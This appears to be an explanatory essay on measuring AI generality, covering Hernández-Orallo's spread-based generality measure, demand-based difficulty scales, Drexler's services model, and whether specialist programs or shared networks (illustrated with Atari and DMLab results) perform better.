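- **Generality:** Γ = 1/S.

Suppose an agent solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond it. Its capability is H and its first moment is H²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If it instead failed some of the easy tasks and solved equally many hard ones, its capability would stay the same but its spread would rise. In the idealised case where success falls off along a normal distribution, the spread is that distribution's standard deviation.

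Perfectly general agents are easy to predict. If such an agent solves a task, it also solves every easier one. The more capable of two such agents solves everything the other can.

### Three agents with the same average

In a simple example, difficulty runs from 0 to 4 and is divided into four levels, each one unit wide and with the same number of tasks. A steady agent solves everything at the two easiest levels and nothing above them. A patchy agent solves half the tasks at every level. An upside-down agent solves everything at the two hardest levels and nothing below them. All three solve half the tasks overall.

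| | Success at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Capability (Ψ) | First moment (M) | Spread (S) | Generality (Γ) | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Patchy | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upside-down | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 | −1 |

For the patchy agent, Ψ is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and M is 0.5 × 4²/2 = 4, so S is √(8 − 4) = 2.

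The last column puts generality on a scale from −1 to +1, which allows comparison between tests with different difficulty scales. If q is the highest difficulty, let

x = [S² − Ψ(q − Ψ)] / [Ψ(q − Ψ)]

Normalised generality is the square root of the absolute value of x, with the opposite sign to x. The published formula omits the sign, so it takes the square root of a negative number whenever an agent does better on easy tasks. Zero means success doesn't depend on difficulty, and a negative value means the agent tends to fail on the easier tasks.

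The patchy agent might be failing every task in some domain, such as anything that involves other people. The measure is attractive partly because these failures lower the score even if the tester never thought of that domain as a category. But an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would produce the same curve. In *I.G*, an earlier report on the idea, Hernández-Orallo (2018) separates the two cases by counting a task as solved only if the agent's expected success on it is above a threshold, such as 70%, which requires repeated attempts at each task.

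Generality in this sense does not measure how much an agent can do, so it is useful only alongside a measure of capability. Under the formula, an agent has infinite generality whether it solves only the easiest level, all four levels, or none, because its spread is zero in each case.

### What the tests on people, animals and machines found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to data from many kinds of test. The table gives the mean normalised generality in each group and its correlation with capability.

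| Task | Agents | Basis of difficulty | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as many dots as possible in a maze | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as size and density of dots | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Complete a series of letters | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognise a distorted image | People, macaques, six neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
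| Tell a new odour from an old one | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Sort irises into three species | 419 programs | Share of the ten most similar flowers that are of another species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Sort irises into three species | The same programs | Number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Play 45 Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Ranking of the scores | 0.83 | −0.17 |
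| Solve physical problems | 53 orangutans | Ranking of the scores | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference distribution of scores | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Most of the correlations are close to zero, so agents with higher ability were usually neither more nor less general. The 0.92 for image recognition is probably misleading, because the images covered a narrow range of difficulty, and an agent that gets nearly everything right on a narrow range will look general. The results for two computer chess championships are hard to use, because the mean for 2015 is lower than for 2005 in the paper's summary (0.41 against 0.73) but higher in its description.

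Individual results show that ability and generality don't always go together. Two programs for the letter series, both built around arithmetic progressions, were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method but failed simple ones that didn't. In the mazes, about 13% of people had negative generality, perhaps because they relied on a strategy that suits only some mazes. The rats' success declined only slightly as the number of odours grew, which casts doubt on the idea that rats fail beyond a fixed memory capacity.

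Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But in one set of simple reinforcement learning environments in their own data, Q-learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. The comparison also predates current language models, so it doesn't show how general they are.

The data are limited in two ways. Several of the tests contain only one kind of problem, such as mazes or letter series, so a high score shows evenness across a much narrower range than human cognition. Some generality is also guaranteed when difficulty is based on the agents' own scores, because if "easy" means that most agents succeeded, most agents will do well on the easy tasks. This may partly explain the high means in the last three rows.

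### Generality without a task list or a hidden trait

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that generality is all an evaluator needs to assume. They distinguish it from two ideas that often accompany it. One is stability, the assumption that a fixed set of tasks will keep on representing what matters. The other is realism, the assumption that scores reflect a hidden trait called intelligence. They define generality as expected performance:

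E(M) = average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task.

They illustrate the argument with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance across all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third tries to model a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single description of it fits the conflicting requirements of the three sports. The example explains the distinctions well but proves little. The first engineer succeeds partly by knowing all three sports in advance, and so also works from a fixed list, while the third engineer's failure is built into the example.

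The case against realism is stronger. Scores on different tasks could rise together because the tasks have overlapping demands, without a single underlying trait. Dhar and colleagues accept that intelligence may exist and argue only that evaluators gain nothing by assuming it. They also compare models' ARC scores with users' preferences to show that tests of intelligence can be poor guides to usefulness.

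Their case against stability mostly shifts the difficulty to choosing Q. An evaluator who rejects a permanent list of tasks can replace them as needs change, but the choice of Q still affects the average, much as the choice of reference machine affects Legg and Hutter's score.

Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average isn't enough. Two models can have the same mean even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest, and their scores would diverge if the mix of tasks changed. This is a good reason to report the whole characteristic curve. It also counts against their own definition, which is an average and gives all three agents in the earlier example a score of 0.5.

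#### The restated spread formula

To describe the shape of the curve, Dhar and colleagues attribute a spread formula to the 2021 paper, but write it differently:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. They keep the definition of generality as 1/S. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty H, h̄ is H/2 and S² is H³/12. The original spread is zero whatever H is, whereas this one grows as the agent becomes more able.

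| | Original generality | Restated generality |
|---|---|---|
| Solves levels 1 and 2 | Infinite | 1.22 |
| Solves all four levels | Infinite | 0.43 |
| Solves half of every level | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Solves levels 3 and 4 only | 0.35 | 1.22 |

The restated formula gives an agent that solves every task a lower generality score than one that fails half of them. It also gives the same score to an agent that solves only the easy half and one that solves only the hard half, because it measures distance from the middle of the agent's successes instead of from the easy end of the scale. Dividing by capability to get an ordinary variance would not help, since the result would still grow with H. The 2021 version is the better one to use. The mistake doesn't affect the argument for looking beyond the mean.

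#### The multitask bound

Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to test on many tasks. Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random from Q and asks m questions on each. They first bound the gap between the measured error and the true average error over all tasks by a quantity of the order of

√[(C + ln(n/δ))/m] + √[(C + ln(1/δ))/n]

C reflects how flexible the class of models is, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The first term covers the limited number of questions per task and the second covers the limited number of tasks. They then replace the sum with a single term:

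√[(C + ln(1/δ))/(nm)]

From this they conclude that testing n tasks instead of one reduces the error by a factor of √n.

The single term doesn't follow from the sum. With 25 tasks and 100 questions on each, and leaving out C, the logarithms and the constants, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while the single term is 0.02. More questions on the same 25 tasks would bring the single term closer to zero, but the sum could never fall below 0.2, because more questions on one task, such as solving chess problems, don't show whether a model can do a different one, such as summarising a contract.

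For one finished model tested on n tasks with m questions each, the variance of the measured average is V₁/n + V₂/(nm), where V₁ is the variance between tasks and V₂ is the typical variance within a task. Using n tasks instead of one reduces the standard error by a factor of √n. Once each task has a reasonable number of questions, adding tasks reduces the error much more than adding questions. These results assume that tasks are drawn at random from Q, but benchmark designers rarely choose them that way.

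### Difficulty for whom?

The 2021 measure's most serious weakness is that its results depend on the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo acknowledged in the 2018 report that changing the scale changes capability even if tasks stay in the same order, as they do in a switch to a logarithmic scale. In the four-level example, the steady and patchy agents both have a capability of 2. If each level were twice as wide as the one before (1, 2, 4 and 8 units), the steady agent's capability would be 3 and the patchy agent's 7.5. The steady agent's generality would remain infinite, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of its successes and failures.

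Reordering the tasks can distort the measure more. If a different scale ranked the steady agent's solved tasks as the hardest, the agent's normalised generality would drop from +1 to −1. The effect was milder in the iris data, where the correlation between capability and generality changed sign with the difficulty scale, although the flowers and programs were the same in both analyses. Which program was most capable, and which was most general, also changed.

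A machine could look erratic just because the tasks it finds hard differ from the ones people find hard. For example, long multiplication is hard for people but trivial for a calculator, and recognising a face is the reverse. But difficulty has to be defined independently of the agent. If it were defined by what each agent finds hard, every agent would succeed on its "easy" tasks, fail on its "hard" ones, and count as perfectly general, which would make the measure useless.

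One reply is to derive difficulty from the computation a task requires, as Levin complexity does for the letter series. People's mean generality on that scale was 0.45, so the scale matches human difficulty to some extent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that a universal measure of this type may be possible for all tasks, though it would still need an agreed reference machine.

### Scales based on what tasks demand

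Another reply is to describe what each task requires instead of giving it one overall difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. In one example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

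Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 normally counts as good agreement.

Zhou and colleagues then plotted 18 characteristic curves for each of 15 language models. For each curve, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being plotted, so that a model's other weaknesses would interfere less. A model's ability is roughly the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the level-5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

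The method can explain results that look contradictory. In the final version of their study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another. The model's abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5, well above the levels of 0 to 2 that typical questions in the easier benchmark require, but close to the levels of 4 or 5 typical of the harder one.

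The scales can be tested as measures of difficulty for machines by how well they predict a model's success. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success from the demand ratings and an estimate of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared it with programs that used the text of the questions. Each score below is the chance that a program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5.

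| Basis of prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word meanings in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings hold up best on unfamiliar material, which is good evidence that people and language models share some sources of difficulty. But the match is far from complete. The score for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks, but that figure probably comes from GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

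GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the most predictable model, so the scales might partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o. Any such effect is probably small, because Llama-3.1-405B was almost as predictable at 0.87. A bigger limitation is that the benchmarks had few questions at level 5 or above. The scales need to be extended before they can separate today's strongest models, and Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of levels to do this.

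The results also complicate the case against hidden traits, because describing tasks by the abilities they require can predict which questions a model will get wrong, which an average score can't do. Evaluators may therefore have good reason to assume several hidden abilities, even if they don't need to assume a single one called intelligence.

Having 18 scales creates a new problem, because level 4 in logic may not be as demanding as level 4 in social science. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, answer "difficult for whom?" with the population of the whole world. They define the level of a task as

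L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed. The base B determines how quickly success becomes rarer from one level to the next. A task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3 if B is 10, but at about level 5 if B is 4. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each scale so that the levels become comparable.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start with results from school assessments and cognitive tests, then use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in age, education and health. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. The low errors are encouraging, but they can't confirm the estimates for people whom none of the tests reached. After using the estimates to recalibrate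 their scales, they found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

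## The view that many specialised programs are enough

A collection of specialised programs could cover as many tasks as one general program, and each could do its own task better than the general program would. Someone who wants a translation, a protein structure and a driverless taxi may not care whether one system provides all three. However, someone or something has to build another specialist for each new task.

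### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing set of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating text or spotting pedestrians for a self-driving car. Complex services combine simpler ones, much as a company combines the work of different specialists. Drexler argues that fields like chemistry, accounting and mechanical engineering depend little on one another, so specialised systems can learn them in parallel and merging them would bring little benefit.

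The model also covers learning. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. For AI that people use as a tool, each capability is a potential service, so general AI would be a service that develops new services. It would interpret a request, suggest designs, build and test a system, and improve it after release. The developing system doesn't have to change itself. For example, it can build a French translator as a separate program, whereas a person who learns French changes their own brain.

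Separating development from use has practical advantages. The finished translator doesn't need to contain the machinery that built it, and its developers can test a stable version before releasing it. They can also pool experience from many copies. For example, data from a fleet of self-driving cars can improve the software in each one. Drexler's main concern was safety. In this model, services with limited tasks provide the benefits of AGI without a single agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals.

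Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the space, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. A program could match tasks with services by representing both as long lists of numbers and looking for the closest match. The online retailer Alibaba was already recommending products this way, with billions of items and customers.

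If no existing specialist covers a task, a slower system trains a new one. If no such system can handle the task, a broader system that uses more resources searches for new architectures and training methods. The collection therefore has no fixed list of tasks, and Drexler concludes that it would itself be general AI. But in 2019 Drexler expected people to keep defining what these automated searches could look for "for some time to come".

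### Why specialists can be better and cheaper

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialised programs perform better because every system has limited capacity, and training on unrelated tasks can pull its weights in conflicting directions. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is accurate because it was designed and trained for that one problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

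Proponents of this view also argue that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but energy spent learning one task may also help with others. Only experiments on joint training can show how often it does.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* applies the case for specialists to agents, which are systems that carry out work in many steps by calling language models and other software. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, points out that most of these calls are narrow and repetitive. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion weights. It makes three practical claims:

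- **Cost:** a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.
- **Speed of change:** developers can adapt a small model overnight, with a few hours of computation on graphics chips.
- **Reliability:** a model that has learned a single output format is less likely to produce something that other software can't read.

According to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), the paper's case studies estimate that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open agent systems. Suppose the share is 60%, all calls originally cost the same, and the small model is 20 times cheaper. The total cost then falls to 0.4 + 0.6/20 = 0.43 of the original. About 93% of that remaining cost comes from calls to the large model, so making the small model cheaper still would save little.

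Small models can also produce better results than large ones. *Exstill* describes a model with 8 billion weights that learned to choose from more than ten thousand software tools. It outperformed a model with 402 billion weights on ToolBench, a test based on real online services. This is good evidence that a small model can be better at one well-defined skill. But *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* acknowledges research in which large models beat small ones on broader language tasks, including some small models trained from scratch for the task.

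Specialised programs are also easier to test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that a system with one task gives testers an obvious target, a limited set of uses and results that others can reproduce. *Just aware enough* (2026) adds that a limited scope makes a system easier to explain, monitor and regulate. However, these advantages apply to each program separately. If a job passes through ten programs and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 90% of the time. Testers must also check the combinations, and a collection that can combine its programs freely may be as hard to test as a general-purpose model.

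### The dispatcher and task n + 1

Suppose a programmer extends the switch that combined AlphaZero's three networks into a dispatcher that picks among n specialists. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this the "big-switch approach". If the dispatcher recognises task i with probability rᵢ, the right specialist scores sᵢ and the others score nothing, the whole system's score is

Sᵢ = rᵢ sᵢ

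If the system recognises the task 98% of the time and passes it to a specialist that scores 95%, the system scores about 93%. To a user, it is a single system that does n tasks almost as well as the specialists do.

By some definitions, a collection of specialised programs can count as a general system. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) counts a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, however it works internally. By the same rule, a large company that sells one service is specialised, even though its staff also handle accounts, sales and recruitment. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accepts that a general agent might be only a scheduler for specialised ones, in which case the intelligence belongs to the complete system.

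The collection's weakness appears at task n + 1, such as a board game for which nobody has built a specialist program. A specialist in a similar game might play it adequately, but otherwise the dispatcher has no suitable program to choose, however well it recognises games. If people then build the missing specialist, the ability to handle new games is theirs, which is Chollet's point about skill that developers supply. If a program in the collection builds it without help, the collection can learn. A tester therefore has to decide whether the builder is part of the system.

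The cost of adding another specialised program depends on whether it can reuse earlier learning. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In its invented example, training a separate model from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, while training a foundation model costs $999 billion once and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. For n tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are 1,000n and 999 + n.

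| Tasks | Separate models from scratch | One foundation model, adapted for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The criticism is only partly fair, because Drexler did suggest finding a network that already does a similar task and adapting it. But he imagined many such starting points, whereas a few very broad models are now used for a huge variety of tasks.

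*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still predicts that specialists will be common, because a general model costs more to run. After adapting a general model for translation, a company would want to compress it as much as possible without losing too much quality. A model that did a chief executive's job, however, might need all its breadth. So even if companies mostly use specialists, they may need a general model to make them cheaply.

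### Where present designs blur the line

Many large networks contain a form of dispatcher. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component selects a few of many subnetworks, or experts, for each piece of input. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the selector gives it, the combined output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where most of the gᵢ are zero, so the network can skip those experts and save computation. Drexler describes a translation system with thousands of experts, which specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. Goldfeder and colleagues see such designs as an admission that sharing all the weights among all tasks has limits.

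This is evidence for specialisation inside a network, but not for separate programs. The translation experts specialised in odd features of grammar and meaning, not in whole tasks that a user might request. Training also adjusts the selector and the experts together, so they are parts of one learned system. To handle task n + 1, developers would normally train the whole network further rather than add a new expert.

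#### Routing between models

A routing service sends each request to one of several complete models. It is much closer to the dispatcher, since the models may come from different companies and share no weights. Whether it performs better than a single model depends on how much the models' strengths differ.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested this with seven models on 500 real software problems. The best model solved 76.8% of the problems, and 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. A router they trained to choose a model from the text of each problem gained only 0.41 percentage points over the best single model, much less than the 10 points that a good router could seemingly gain. The router's true effect could well be zero (95% confidence interval −1.83 to 2.85).

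Luck can explain such a gap. Suppose model A solves any problem with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, although A is the better choice on every problem. Two attempts by A would raise this to 0.91. Shi and Assunção simulated models that differed in overall ability but had no special strengths, and found gaps about as large as the real one.

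A separate set of repeated runs by two older models did show some real specialisation. When the weaker model beat the stronger one on a problem in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% in the simulation. But this happened on only about 15 of 522 problems. Specialisation explained 4.6% of the variation in results, compared with 53% for problem difficulty and 42% for differences between runs of the same model.

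These results are strong evidence that routing among general models helps little on programming tasks. We can infer little from them about a collection that includes AlphaFold and a chess engine, whose strengths don't overlap. The router also used only simple features of each problem, so a better one might gain more. No router could have helped with the 64 problems that all seven models failed, which are this system's version of task n + 1.

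#### Tools and teams

A language model that calls tools can do tasks that it couldn't do alone. For example, it can decide to send a protein sequence to AlphaFold and then explain AlphaFold's prediction. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* distinguishes systems in which a language model decides which tools to call and when from systems in which ordinary code controls the sequence and calls language models for particular steps. Such code usually needs a programmer's help with an unfamiliar task, whereas a language model that chooses the tools can try a new combination of them. If the model can also write new tools, it does the work of Drexler's service-building service.

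A team of agents may look like many systems but run on one set of weights. A developer can run a hundred copies of a model and have some write plans and others criticise them. The copies share everything learned in training but have separate contexts, so what one copy has just found may not be available to the others. A tester could therefore count one system or a hundred, depending on whether they count sets of weights or separate memories.

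In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler takes the spread of such designs as support for the services model. Drexler recommends that competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out tasks with set budgets and limits. The trend supports Drexler's prediction that AI would come as many components in many roles, but it is weaker support for narrow learning, because the components are often copies or adapted versions of the same general model.

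### Objections to the services model

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) accepts that AI services may replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. It doubts that collections of services will stay competitive once such a system exists, because many complex tasks are hard to split into separate parts. For example, a writer working on an essay about someone's ideas has to keep an overall impression of those ideas in mind and revise it while writing, so it is hard to see how separate services could handle the understanding and the writing.

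People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once, in a system that can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Drexler's partial answer is that any number of larger services can call the same specialist program, so improving a speech recogniser helps every product that uses it. But sharing a finished skill in this way doesn't let the speech recogniser learn from what a translation program has learned about grammar.

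*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* argues that a system that coordinates services for an unfamiliar job would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans. That would make it much like the general agent that the services were supposed to replace. Drexler could divide the coordinator into services as well, but those services would have to compete with a coordinator that learned the whole job at once.

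General methods have also often overtaken hand-built ones. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that make good use of more computation tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, but distinguish building in knowledge of a domain from training only on that domain. As computation grows, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model could still benefit from training only on proteins. AlphaZero supports this distinction, because its general learning procedure replaced handwritten chess knowledge and still produced a network that plays only chess. The bitter lesson is therefore a much weaker argument against specialised programs trained by a general method than against those designed by hand.

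### AlphaFold and the path to AGI

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Legg whether systems for particular domains, such as AlphaFold, contribute to AGI. Legg answered that DeepMind might learn something relevant from them, but said, "I don't see them as likely being on the path to AGI". The company builds them, like its systems for weather forecasting and fusion reactors, because the problems are worth solving.

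The remark counts against the idea that researchers could reach AGI simply by adding more systems like AlphaFold. With a thousand such programs, people would still have to notice the next problem, gather the data and design the next program. The remark is also compatible with the claim that specialised programs can provide much of what people want from AI. AlphaFold is valuable to biologists whether or not it leads to anything more general.

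A collection of specialised programs that could build new specialists by itself would be a general learner. *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (2018) describes general intelligence as the algorithm that discovers and builds narrow solutions. On this account, a general system can beat a specialist only by creating a better specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the term AGI, but their position is close to this one because they would judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. Drexler's full model, which includes a service for developing services, also describes a general learner, although the learning takes place in that service and not in the specialists.

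A builder that starts afresh for each specialist has what Legg calls one-algorithm generality. The collection can keep every finished specialist, so adding a new one need not damage the old ones. A tester could check whether the collection also benefits from experience by recording the data, computation and human work that each new specialist requires. If tasks are similarly difficult, the builder design and hardware stay the same, and the hundredth specialist requires as much as the tenth, the collection has grown without getting better at learning. A fall in these requirements would show that earlier tasks were helping with later ones.

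## Can one network match separate networks trained task by task?

Tasks that share one set of weights can help or hinder each other, and experiments have found both effects. In 2018, one network trained on 30 similar 3D tasks slightly outscored 30 separate networks, while one trained on 57 Atari games did far worse than 57 separate ones. Some joint networks from 2025 and 2026 beat separate ones, usually because they are larger or their developers changed the training method.

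A fair test gives the shared network and the separate networks the same data, computation and tuning. Size is harder to match, because the shared network could be as large as one separate network or as large as all of them combined. Few experiments control for all of these factors, so the ones that come closest deserve the most weight.

### Atari games as a test of generality

*The Arcade Learning Environment* gives three reasons for using Atari 2600 games. The games are varied enough to support a claim of generality, they are interesting enough to represent practical problems, and independent companies made them, so AI researchers couldn't design the test to suit their own methods. The console is simple. A program sees a screen of 160 × 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions.

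The researchers tuned their own programs on five games and then tested them on 50 others. One program, which was designed to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest. Learning programs beat simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of the 55 games. In some of the others, including *Tennis*, the best policy was to do nothing, because a player who never serves can't lose points.

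*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to carry out Q-learning. DeepMind used the same architecture and settings for 49 games, having chosen the settings through an informal search on five of them. But it trained a separate network on each game, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, so only the algorithm was general across games.

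To compare games with different scoring systems, Mnih and colleagues used a human-normalised score:

score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. The tester practised each game for about two hours and played without sound. The study counted a score above 75% as human level, and DQN reached that in 29 games. Because the threshold is below the tester's own score, the figure of 29 doesn't support the statement in Gibney's article that DQN beat the tester in more than half of the games.

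### Why the mean, the median and the worst game disagree

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared several agents that learn each game separately. One was MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of a game instead of being given the rules.

| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median score | 1,933% | 2,382% |
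| Score at the 5th percentile of games | 117% | 0.03% |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Mean with each score capped at 100% | 100% | 89.9% |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, but it did no better than random play in *Venture*. Extreme scores raise its mean. Its 27,469% in *Beam Rider*, for example, adds about 482 percentage points to the average over 57 games. The median is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it doesn't measure how badly an agent does in its worst games, since the 28 lowest scores could all drop to zero without changing it.

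The games also differ in how much room they leave above the human baseline. In *Skiing*, random play scores −17,098, the tester scored −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272. Perfect play therefore earns a normalised score of only 108%, which would add almost nothing to a mean of several thousand per cent. Capping every score at 100% removes this distortion and shows how close an agent comes to human level across the set. However, the capped mean can't distinguish between agents that have passed the baseline in every game, and the baseline may understate what people can do.

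Agent57 reached the baseline in every game partly by adjusting its behaviour as it learned. Its network learns 32 policies, which differ in how much they explore and how far ahead they value rewards. A separate controller tracks which policies are earning the most points and uses them more often. *Skiing* gives its reward late, so an agent has to value rewards very far ahead, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that always doing so made an earlier agent unstable across the full set of games. The controller lets the same program treat *Skiing* differently from other games without anyone retuning it.

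This breadth required a lot of practice. Agent57 passed the baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, which is about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. Later work reduced the amount needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that an agent called MEME scored about 862,000 in *Asterix* after 200 million frames, compared with 763,000 for Agent57 after 90 billion. In *Alien*, however, MEME's score after a billion frames was only about a third of Agent57's. Comparisons between agents can therefore depend on how much practice each one had.

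### Two closely matched tests with opposite results

*IMPALA* (2018), which describes a DeepMind system for training agents on many machines, reports two unusually direct comparisons between joint and separate training. One used DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, including navigation, following instructions and laser tag, and the other used the 57 Atari games. In both cases the shared network had to identify the task from the screen.

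| | Separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|
| DMLab-30, capped mean, same kind of tuning | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| DMLab-30, capped mean, extra tuning for the shared network | 44.5% | 49.4% |
| Atari, uncapped mean, extra tuning for the shared network | 957.6% | 176.9% |

The first row is the fairest comparison. Both designs were tuned over the same range of settings, and the separate networks had to use the same group of settings for all 30 tasks. The shared network had only about a thirtieth of their combined weights. Its two-point lead could be due to chance, because the lead is small and the table gives only the best result for each design. But the result does show that sharing one network reduced performance little or not at all on these tasks. According to *IMPALA*, the language and laser-tag tasks benefited most clearly from transfer.

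On Atari, each separate network trained on 200 million frames, and the shared network trained on the same number per game. The shared network also had the advantage of an automatic method that adjusted its settings during training, while the separate networks kept fixed ones, but it still scored much lower. The uncapped mean probably exaggerates the gap, for the reasons *Beam Rider* illustrates, but the shared network's median was also low, at 59.7%.

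The DMLab tasks have more in common with each other than the Atari games do. They all use a first-person view and the same physics, so a network that learns to recognise a wall or turn a corner can use that skill in almost all of them. Atari games differ in appearance, rules and scoring, so a network can reuse less of what it learns from one game in another.

### How tasks help and hinder each other

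The loss measures a network's errors during training. Its gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. When two tasks share weights, each has its own gradient, and training moves the shared weights in the direction opposite to the sum of the two.

Suppose a single weight w controls how strongly a network favours firing at an approaching object. In game A the object is an enemy and the ideal value is 1. In game B it is an ally and the ideal value is −1. The losses are

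L_A = (w − 1)² and L_B = (w + 1)²

If w starts at 0, the gradient is −2 for game A and +2 for game B. The two gradients cancel, so joint training leaves w at 0 and both losses at 1. Two separate networks would each reach a loss of 0.

The conflict disappears if the network has an input that distinguishes the games. Let c be a cue such as the background colour, equal to 1 in game A and −1 in game B, and let the tendency to fire be w + uc, where u is a second weight. At the start, both games have a gradient of −2 for u, so they push it in the same direction. Their gradients for w still cancel, so training reaches u = 1 with w at 0, which is perfect for both games. Interference therefore depends on both the tasks and whether the network has enough spare capacity to represent the difference between them.

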